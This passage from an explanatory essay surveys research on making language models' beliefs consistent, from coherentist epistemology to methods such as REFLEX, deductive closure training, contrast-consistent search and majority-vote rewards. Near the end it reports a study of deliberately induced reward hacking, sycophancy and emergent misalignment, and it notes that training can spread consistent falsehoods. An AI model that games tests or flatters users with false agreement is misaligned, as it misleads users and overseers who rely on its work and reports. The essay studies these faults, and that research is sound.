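A model's views can also change as its context fills with other people's arguments. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a task. In some tasks, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question, or one tried to persuade the other. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or did its own research, then answered political questions again.

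| Model | Changed stated views after debate | After persuasion | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |

These changes may be reasonable, since moral dilemmas are hard and a good argument might give a model reason to change its view. Some answers would also change by chance if researchers asked again. But chance probably explains little of the change after reading, because GPT-5 changed so few of its political views after doing research.

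Stated views and actions didn't always change together. Geng and colleagues also gave the models practical tasks in which each choice implied an opinion. After research, GPT-5 changed 9.9% of its choices but only 1.7% of its stated views. During persuasion, stated views changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A longer context can therefore leave a model's actions inconsistent with its stated views, even if it makes those views more consistent with one another.

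A model may change an answer only because it couldn't solve the problem, which can make tests like these hard to interpret. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using multiple-choice questions on which every option was correct. They tested whether a model's beliefs stayed consistent as they added more text to its context. Size alone didn't make models more consistent, but further pretraining on computer code and mathematics did. The models with this training also made more logical errors, so keeping a stable belief and reasoning correctly from it seem to be partly separate abilities.

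### Arguing a model out of 2 + 2 = 4

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested five beliefs that should be much harder to dislodge than political opinions: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat, that evolution is true, that people have landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They challenged each belief 20 times in one conversation, without offering specific evidence against it. Some challenges appealed to friendship and trust, while others questioned whether a language model could know anything. They used eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

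Every model gave in at some point, either by accepting a false claim or by refusing to take a position. The newer models resisted appeals to friendship better, but sceptical arguments still worked on them. A model might concede that its confidence was only a product of its training data, then agree that the same was true of its confidence in arithmetic, and then withdraw its claim that 2 + 2 = 4.

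In these conversations, the models stuck to a recent concession and gave up something they had every reason to keep believing. A person might admit that she couldn't answer the sceptic and still believe in arithmetic, as Harman would allow. Sokol and colleagues report that none of the models did this when they gave in. But the researchers didn't test people, who might also have given in or just played along. The models could have been playing along too, although the researchers excluded replies that openly said so.

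The test was also very strict, because the researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as having given in at a particular point if it did so in any of the five runs. With 20 challenges, each model had 100 chances to fail on each belief. If it had an independent 1% chance of failing each time, it would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once. Real replies within a conversation aren't independent, but the example shows how a belief could survive nearly every challenge and still count as abandoned.

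The test also doesn't show how entrenched these beliefs are, because entrenchment is relative to other beliefs. A model might give up 2 + 2 = 4 after 15 challenges but give up a café's closing time after one. Sokol and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out. The results show that models can be argued out of their most basic beliefs, but not that these beliefs are as easy to change as any other.

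## Methods that make language models' answers agree logically

A developer who wants a model's answers to agree has to find a way to score them together. Pres and colleagues propose adding a score of this kind to the usual training objective. Training then maximizes:

L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

L(θ) is the usual objective, such as the log-probability of good example answers. The consistency score φ is 0 if the answers y to a set of related questions x agree and −1 if they conflict. E is the average over the answers the model might give, and λ is a weight the developer chooses.

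The usual objective has to be kept alongside the consistency score because a model can get a perfect consistency score by never saying anything definite. Suppose one model gives Lewis's three original answers about Princeton, and another answers "It's hard to say" each time. The first gets a consistency score of −1 and the second gets 0. Suppose also that the usual objective awards a point for each correct answer, and that the consistency score is multiplied by a weight λ and added to those points. On Lewis's corrected view, only his belief that the street and the tracks are parallel was right, so the first model's total is 1 − λ and the second's is 0. The first model therefore scores higher when λ is 0.5 but lower when λ is 2. A model that answers all three questions correctly gets 3 for any λ.

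A developer could also require perfect consistency instead of rewarding it. But training adjusts weights in small steps, and a pass-or-fail rule doesn't show which step would help. Pres and colleagues therefore expect developers to enforce such rules while the model is answering, by discarding answers that break them. Another option is to collect answers that agree and fine-tune the model on them. Researchers had tried versions of both methods before 2025.

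### A reasoner outside the model

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, built REFLEX, a program that wraps around a language model and revises its answers. Given a multiple-choice question, REFLEX turns each option into a statement and prompts the model to label it true or false. It then prompts the model for reasons, meaning other statements that would together imply the first one, and checks whether the model labels those statements true and the inference valid. It repeats this for each reason and adds the negation of each statement, producing a graph of statements joined by rules.

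REFLEX gives each claim and each inference rule a weight based on the model's confidence in it. Changing a belief adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, and leaving a rule broken adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight. REFLEX then searches for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty.

In one of the researchers' examples, the model was asked whether giraffes give live birth and whether spiders do. It answered yes to both, with higher confidence for spiders. The weights below are invented to show the calculation.

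| Claim | Model's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Giraffes give live birth. | True | 0.7 |
| Spiders give live birth. | True | 0.8 |
| Mammals give live birth. | True | 0.9 |
| Giraffes are mammals. | True | 0.9 |

Two rules connect these claims: the last two claims together imply the first (weight 0.9), and at most one option can be correct (weight 1). REFLEX also requires at least one option to be correct, regardless of the penalty.

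| Change | Cost of changed beliefs | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reject the claim about spiders | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reject the claim about giraffes | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Reject the claims about giraffes and about mammals | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

No other combination has a lower penalty, so REFLEX rejects the claim about spiders. Without the two claims about mammals, rejecting the claim about giraffes would have had a lower penalty, 0.7, and the answer would have been wrong. The real graphs had more than 350 nodes on average, far too many to try every combination, so Kassner and colleagues used a variant of a SAT solver.

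REFLEX was tested on three sets of science questions, with a model of 11 billion weights. Consistency was measured as how often the system believed a rule's conclusion when it believed the rule's premises.

| Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency with REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy with REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
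| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 points, but some gain was almost guaranteed because its solver is designed to reduce the penalty for broken rules. Accuracy is a more independent test, and it hardly changed, so REFLEX either changed few final answers or made about as many wrong as it corrected.

Kassner and colleagues also examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them it had missed a rule it needed, and in about 30% it had failed to correct a false belief. For example, the model assigned high confidence to the statements that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. It had correctly labeled the statement that deltas can always provide fresh water false, but REFLEX reversed that answer to make it consistent with the other two.

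REFLEX makes only the program around the model more consistent, because the model's weights don't change. Like a truth maintenance system, it keeps the record of reasons outside the part that supplies the claims. If asked directly, the model would still answer that spiders give live birth. REFLEX also builds a new graph for each question, so its answers to different questions can conflict.

### Training on what follows

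*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make a model more consistent by changing its weights. The method starts with a "seed" statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model. The model writes statements that the seed implies and others that contradict it, and estimates the probability that each is true. A program then picks the most probable combination of true and false labels in which, if the seed is true, the statements it implies are true and those that contradict it are false. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the statements labeled true.

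Suppose the seed is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.3 to the implication "The UK is famous for country music" and 0.8 to the contradiction "Country music originated in the United States". If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.036. If the seed is false, the other two can take their more probable values, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.224. The program therefore rejects the seed, despite its initial probability of 0.6, and trains the model on the statement that country music originated in the United States.

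The check compares each statement only with the seed, so once the program has rejected the seed, it could accept both "Country music originated in the United States" and "Country music originated in Canada".

Akyürek and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a small model by today's standards. One test had 250 pairs of similar claims, with one true and one false claim in each pair. For example, one pair said that the actor Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland. For the results in the table, the model wrote its own seeds.

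| Training | Called both claims true | Labelled both correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Seeds it thought probable | 20.4% | 47.6% |
| With contradictions | 12.0% | 47.6% |
| With implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 49.6% |

Most of the improvement came from training the model on statements it already labeled true. Adding contradictions made it accept both claims in a pair less often, but it didn't label more pairs correctly. The consistency check seemed to help on a larger set of claims, where accuracy was 83.5% with the check and 77.5% without. Training on the seeds alone gave 80.0%, which was not significantly worse than the best result.

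Deductive closure training was more clearly useful for making a new fact change a model's related answers. When the researchers added ten invented facts and asked questions that depended on them, accuracy was 0.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 41.7% with the best version of the method. With 1,000 facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. The method also reduced the reversal curse. With it, models trained on statements naming a celebrity's parent could name that parent's child 48.3% of the time, up from 2.2%, though gains on other reversed facts were much smaller.

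Because the method changes the model's weights, any improvement carries over into new conversations. But it spreads false starting statements as well as true ones. When researchers add a new fact, they tell the program to treat the starting statement as true, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use this to train a model on consistent falsehoods.

They also prove that a simplified version of the method, without the consistency check, makes a correct answer more probable under certain conditions. Suppose the model answers a question correctly half the time, and its answers to related seed questions have at least an 80% chance of being right. For the proof to apply, seeing a correct related answer must raise the model's accuracy on the question to at least 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, on average. The proof relies on the model's starting answers being mostly right and helping it answer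 related questions.

### Looking for truth by its consistency

A model may also have information that its answers don't reveal. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find it without telling the computer which answers were right. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the model's internal activity for each one and gives it a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. The researchers first subtract the average activity for each version, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. They then adjust the probe to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

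(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the axioms require. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would meet this condition, which is another case of avoiding contradiction without committing to an answer. The second term penalizes this because it is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25.

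Across ten sets of questions and five models of the time, the probe's accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead one model, its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's didn't. The formula doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups is the true one, so the researchers reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. The method makes only the probe follow the rule. It doesn't change the model's weights or answers, so the model itself becomes no more consistent.

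Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a great many things besides truth have this pattern, although the method assumes that few do. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, a probe can give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms are then exactly 0, so a probe that tracks the number of letters scores as well as one that tracks the truth.

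The proof doesn't show that a real probe would find such a property, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Many of the probes then learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", and accuracy on the reviews fell to about chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt said what someone called Alice thought of each review, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. The researchers also point to evidence that a simpler method, which only finds the main way the paired statements differ, works 97–98% as well, so the consistency rule may have contributed little even when the probe did find the truth.

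### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a large set of claims as true or false without any correct answers to learn from. It looks for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model could also guess from one another. The score for a set D of claims x with labels y is:

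U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D)

The sum is higher when the model gives each label a high probability after seeing all the others. I(D) counts contradictions between pairs of labels, and α sets the balance between the two. Without I(D), the search could get a high score by labeling every claim true, since identical labels are easy to predict.

The researchers illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. There are four ways to label the claims without contradiction. Two favour honesty and cheating, or lying and correct code, and the model would predict these labels poorly because they don't reflect a single idea. The other two favour honesty and correct code, or lying and cheating, and the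 model gives the first a higher probability. What it learned in pretraining therefore determines which side is labelled "true", which contrast-consistent search couldn't determine.

Finding the best labels for thousands of claims would take too long, so the method uses an approximate search:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
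3. If the new label contradicts another one, it tries the consistent ways of labelling that pair and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It accepts the result if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still accept it, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

The last step helps the search escape a poor set of labels that no single change would improve. With the researchers' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first iteration and about a 2% chance at the thousandth.

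The researchers then fine-tune a model on the labels, which changes its weights. The table compares the accuracy of the resulting Llama 3 models with that of contrast-consistent search and of models trained on labels from people or from the answer key.

| Task | Labels supplied | Accuracy with supplied labels | Internal Coherence Maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
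| Spotting common misconceptions | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | Crowd workers' judgments | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

On the last task, five people who labeled the posts were right only about 60% of the time, even though their labels contained no contradictions.

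Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model (a program that scores replies during reinforcement learning) built from labels of this kind. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models judged the two, so this comparison is less independent than the ones with an answer key. All these tests measured whether answers were good, not how often the trained models still contradicted themselves.

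Logic seems to play a fairly small part in the method's success, and Wen and colleagues think mutual predictability matters most. Removing the penalty for contradictions made results only moderately worse on common misconceptions. The penalty was essential for comparing replies, however, because without it the search gave almost everything the same label. It covers only pairs of claims, so it would miss the contradiction among Lewis's three beliefs. REFLEX could catch that contradiction because its rules can have more than one premise.

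The method can find only ideas that are already prominent in the model. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The resulting labels were no better than random guesses. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a related result, that a family of methods including this one succeeds when the pretrained model's predictions are already close to the process that produced the data.

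### When something else is more prominent than truth

Real tasks may be harder for these methods than the benchmarks are. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search and several other methods on harder data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). In place of Internal Coherence Maximization, they used a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. The model labels some examples, reads them with their labels, and labels again, repeating this several times.

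Researchers first added distractions to mathematics problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points. The researchers then tested the methods on statements by politicians and other public figures. Nearly every method's labels followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts, even though the prompt asked about the facts.

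The second difficulty was unbalanced data. A company looking for malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a random harmless sequence of commands as safer than a random malicious one. Guessing would score 50%. When at least 99% of the examples were harmless, no method that learned without labels scored above 75%. A probe trained on correct answers to a much easier task, comparing numbers, scored 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with a smaller one.

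Finally, the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no agreed answer. The methods assigned about the same confidence to their labels for both. Combining several methods helped in some of these tests, but not reliably. In every test the researchers had an answer key, so they could see when a method had gone wrong. Developers want these methods mainly for questions where nobody has a key. On those questions, labels that tracked political leaning could look as consistent as labels that tracked the truth.

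## When agreement with oneself is a sign of truth

People tend to trust a story more when its parts fit together, and developers tend to trust a language model's answer more when the model gives it repeatedly. Whether this trust is justified depends on why the parts or the answers agree.

### A coherent story can be false

Coherentism is partly a response to the seemingly endless need for reasons. Lucy believes she will pass tomorrow's exam because she believes she has prepared well. She needs a reason for that second belief, then a reason for that reason, and so on. BonJour replied that coherence justifies a whole system of beliefs, and the system then justifies the beliefs in it, so reasons don't have to form a chain.

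The isolation objection is that beliefs can fit together and still give us no information about the world. The clues in a good detective novel all fit the solution, but a reader who took the novel for a news report would have a large, coherent set of false beliefs. People may also make their beliefs more coherent just by working towards a verdict, as the students in the libel case seem to have done.

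### What a second witness adds

C. I. Lewis's comparison with witnesses shows how agreement could still be evidence. Suppose that before anyone testifies, the probability that John was at the scene of a robbery is 0.5. Two witnesses, each right 80% of the time, say that he was there. If they are independent, the probability that both would say so is 0.8 × 0.8 if he was there and 0.2 × 0.2 if he wasn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that he was there is now:

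(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.94

One witness alone would have raised the probability that John was there to 0.8. If the second witness just repeats the first, it stays at 0.8. If she repeats him half the time and otherwise relies on what she saw, it is about 0.86. The two statements are the same whether she always repeats him, sometimes does, or is independent of him, so to work out the probability we also have to know how the witnesses came to make them. "Independent" here means that once we know whether John was there, hearing one witness doesn't help us predict what the other will say.

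BonJour thought that agreement between independent witnesses could justify a belief even if neither had any credibility alone. C. I. Lewis disagreed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proofs by Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson that Lewis was right, given the standard definitions. Suppose two witnesses each toss a coin to decide whether to say that John was there. The chance that both say he was is 25% whether or not he was, so their agreement leaves the probability that he was there at 0.5. Agreement among a thousand such witnesses wouldn't change it either.

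But witnesses don't need much credibility for their agreement to count as evidence. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the right one only 30% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine. If two independent witnesses name John, the probability that he did it is 0.62. If three do, it is 0.86. Mistaken witnesses could name any of the nine innocent suspects, so they are unlikely to name the same one.

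### No measure of coherence guarantees truth

No measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003, and Olsson published a related proof in 2005. Their results apply even when the witnesses reporting the claims are independent, have some credibility and are equally reliable for both sets.

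Two robberies illustrate Olsson's strategy. One has two equally likely suspects, and the other has ten. Each witness either saw the thief and names him, or saw nothing and names a suspect at random. In both cases, two witnesses name John. The table shows the probability that they are right.

| Suspects | If each witness had a 10% chance of seeing the thief | If each had a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
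| Two | 60% | 90% |
| Ten | 33% | 93% |

One well-known measure, proposed by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Here both witnesses make the same claim, so the score is 0.5 / 0.25, or 2, with two suspects and 0.1 / 0.01, or 10, with ten. Agreement when there are ten suspects is more striking, and it is also slightly more likely to be right if the witnesses are fairly good, but much less likely if they are poor. A measure that scored the two-suspect case higher would therefore fail with the better witnesses. If a measure gave both cases the same score, it would avoid ranking them wrongly, but we couldn't use it to choose between them.

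John was more likely to be the culprit from the start in one of the two cases, so a coherentist might object that they differ in more than coherence. Bovens and Hartmann's proof avoids this problem by comparing sets of three claims with the same initial probability. For some pairs of sets, which one is more probable after the witnesses testify depends on how reliable the witnesses are.

Coherentists have several other replies. Huemer now rejects the definition of independence that the proofs use. Others would hold more things equal when comparing two sets, but holding enough equal makes coherence a sign of truth by definition. Staffan Angere used computer simulations to argue that coherence is a useful guide even without a guarantee. For almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was usually also more probable. Olsson, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, himself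 accepts that incoherence is often a good reason to consider revising one's beliefs.

Angere's reply seems the most promising, because people rely on many signs that sometimes mislead them. But it doesn't tell us which cases are misleading. To work that out, we need to know how reliable and independent the sources are, and a measure of how well their claims fit together doesn't include this.

### Five answers from one model

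In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues showed that the voting technique known as self-consistency helped language models of the time solve more reasoning problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual explanation. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of N samples is independently right with probability p. If N is odd, the probability that the majority is right is:

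Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2

Here k is the number of right answers, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N answers are right. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time and a majority of 25 about 85%. If each has a 40% chance, the figures are 32% and 15%, so voting makes the results worse.

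Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. If each of five answers has a 40% chance of being right and no two wrong answers are the same, two right answers are enough to win. The most common answer is then right about 66% of the time. This may be one reason voting suits mathematics, where careless mistakes can lead to many different numbers.

Samples from one model are not independent in the way the formula requires. The words are chosen at random each time, but every sample comes from the same weights, so anything the model has learned wrongly can affect all of them. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of a set of two-option questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Its average accuracy is 60%, but a majority of five samples is right only about 58% of the time, not the 68% expected if every question had a 60% chance. With more samples,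 the majority's accuracy falls towards 50%, because it is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second.

A wrong answer that a model gives nearly every time is sometimes called a self-consistent error. Drawing more samples only makes it look more certain. A model can learn such errors from training text that contains a consistently false rule. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the most common answer can reflect a systematic bias, especially on hard problems.

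### Rewarding the majority answer

Developers can also train a model to give its own majority answer more often. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 64 answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct. The model got a reward of 1 for each answer that matched it and 0 for any other. It trained on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. The table shows the average accuracy of a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

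| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Training on one test also improved the model's results on others, so it hadn't just settled on particular answers. Most of the other models improved too, though one from Mistral fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME. Trained models could even beat the original model's majority vote, which is surprising because their first rewards came only from that vote.

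In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward for longer training on larger sets of questions. At first, the model improved about as quickly as one rewarded for correct answers. When it was trained on 17,398 hard problems, its accuracy on separate tests roughly doubled, peaking after about 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed. The collapse came just as its answers to each question began to agree much more closely. By the end, it was writing nearly random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

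Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can lead it to give the same answer to every question, because those answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that did this. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It received the full reward both times because all its other samples were also 0.

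Partial failures are harder to notice. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in an idealized case, this kind of training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that a model's answers to AIME questions came to agree with one another much faster under majority rewards than under rewards for correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

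When Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, it didn't collapse. They suggest that it quickly settled on one answer to each question. Once all its samples agree, they all get the same reward, so training changes almost nothing. With a large supply of new questions, training keeps pushing the model towards agreement, and the easiest way to reach it may be to give the same answer to every question.

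### When wrong labels cancel out

A model can improve by training on labels that are often wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this puzzling result by pointing out that each training step combines the changes computed from a whole batch of questions. In the paper's measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

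Suppose 100 questions in a batch have wrong labels, and each wrong label pushes the weights equally hard. If the pushes are in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about √100, or 10, times as strong as one push, compared with 100 times if they were all in the same direction. Correct labels tend to push in a shared direction because many problems need the same skills, so in a large enough batch they outweigh unrelated errors.

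Wilson and colleagues compared majority labels with correct labels on five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights. On average, both kinds of label changed the weights in the same direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined change still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The direction stayed the same when the researchers flipped up to 30% of the correct labels at random, but it was lost when they flipped the same share by penalizing the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones.

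So for this kind of training, a model's errors on different questions need to be independent of each other. A model can give the same wrong answer to one problem every time without doing much damage, as long as its other errors are unrelated. A misconception that affects many questions in the same way is more dangerous, and answering 0 to everything is an extreme case. The comparison also holds only for single training steps, and models trained on correct answers throughout still finished ahead.

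### Checking the neighbouring questions

If a model's repeating an answer is weak evidence, its answers to related questions might be stronger. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading text to the context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when several other speakers agreed on Palis.

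The researchers then built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight related facts. Their score multiplies how often the model answers the main question correctly by the geometric mean of how often it answers the m related questions correctly:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose a model always gets the main question right and gets three related questions right 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. Its score is the cube root of the product of those three rates, 0.36, or about 0.71. A score based only on repeating the main answer would be 1.

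Among facts that the models always got right at first, they were more likely to keep their correct answers on those with higher scores. In a test with misleading comments from other speakers, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 16.0 percentage points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 25.7 on the 35% with the lowest. For a Qwen3 model that reasons before answering, the falls were 11.3 and 22.6 points. Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable, since a model may not have enough information to rule out that the other speakers are right.

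But Xu and colleagues needed the correct answers to calculate the score, and they compared only facts that the models already knew. Their results therefore show that knowing related facts is associated with a more stable correct answer, but not that agreement among related answers can identify a correct one. To test that, researchers would have to include questions that a model consistently gets wrong and score only how well its answers fit together. A model with detailed but mistaken beliefs about a subject could score well, as Slocum and colleagues' models might after training on documents about a false claim.

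### Consistency training on models with known faults

Making a model more consistent can also change how it behaves. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, created 108 models with known faults by fine-tuning seven open models of 7 to 70 billion weights. They then trained the faulty models to be more consistent and measured the faults again, in 602 runs altogether. They used four faults:

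- *Reward hacking* is getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that handles only the cases in the test.
- *Emergent misalignment* is harmful behaviour in many situations after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
- *Spurious correlation* is relying on an irrelevant cue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions ambiance.
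- *Sycophancy* here meant confirming a user's wrong answer, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. (It is 6.)

Five of the seven consistency methods produced new training examples from the faulty model's own replies:

- *Self-confidence* samples three replies and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average probability.
- *Diverse decoding* generates replies in several different ways, and a small separate model picks one.
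- *Multi-view consistency* asks for an answer in three formats and keeps it if the standard version agrees with at least one of the others.
- *Self-refinement* has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- *Self-rewarding* has the model score its own reply from 0 to 5, then trains it on the reply with the score attached.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one with a cue that tends to trigger the fault and one without. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches the model to give the same reply to both prompts, while activation consistency training makes its internal activity similar for both. The first column of figures below combines results across methods, and the other two columns show the average change in how often the fault occurred, in percentage points.

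| Fault | Runs in which it became less common | Change with bias-augmented training | Change with activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes unstable faults and strengthens stable ones. Reward hacking took many forms, while sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. To measure this, they compared replies from a smaller and a larger Llama model, which differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The comparison is only indirect evidence of stability, because a fault can look different in two models and still be stable in each.

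They also proved under what conditions choosing among replies makes a fault more common. Suppose a method samples several replies and keeps the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring replies are more likely to show the fault, the method makes it more common, and sampling more replies strengthens the effect. If higher-scoring replies are less likely to show it, the reverse happens. For example, suppose 60% of a model's replies are sycophantic and the method keeps the best of three. If sycophantic replies always score higher than honest ones, the method keeps a sycophantic reply unless all three are honest, so the share of kept replies that are sycophantic rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. If they always score lower, the share falls to 0.6³, or 22%. If the scores are unrelated to sycophancy, it stays at 60%.

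In most of the experiments, the scores were only weakly related to the faults. Sampling only one reply, which leaves nothing to choose from, reduced reward hacking about as much as sampling several. So choosing among replies can't explain most of the effect.

Much of the effect seems to come from training a model on its own outputs. As a control, Africa and Mani had each model write a single reply to each prompt, always using the most probable next word, and trained it on those replies without scoring or choosing any. Reward hacking fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points and became less common in 70% of runs. Emergent misalignment became less common in 80% of runs, though it fell by only 0.8 points on average. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, whereas it rose by 4.2 points with self-confidence and 7.8 with self-refinement.

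Africa and Mani conclude that training on a model's own outputs suppresses unstable faults, while scoring or choosing replies strengthens sycophancy. The control supports the first part well. The second part is less clear, because self-refinement has the model improve one reply rather than choose among several, and a sycophantic model may count more praise as an improvement. Their proof doesn't cover this case, and they acknowledge that their causal explanation is incomplete.

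The effect of consistency training also depends on the model's starting point. It raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the Llama models that had only been pretrained before the researchers added the fault, but had almost no effect in the versions already trained as assistants. Alex Irpan and colleagues had earlier reduced sycophancy with the two methods that use pairs of prompts. Africa and Mani point out that those models usually replied honestly when the prompt contained no cue, so copying these replies extended the honest behaviour to prompts with the cue. Africa and Mani's own models were often sycophantic even without the cue.

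Some of these results may not apply to models in everyday use, since the researchers created the faults deliberately and often relied on other language models to detect them. They also ran each experiment only once on the largest models, where reward hacking seemed to increase rather than fall. However, scores on a test of whether models help with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs as a side effect of consistency training, and the average went from 0.003 to 0.113.

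### Where the outside information came from

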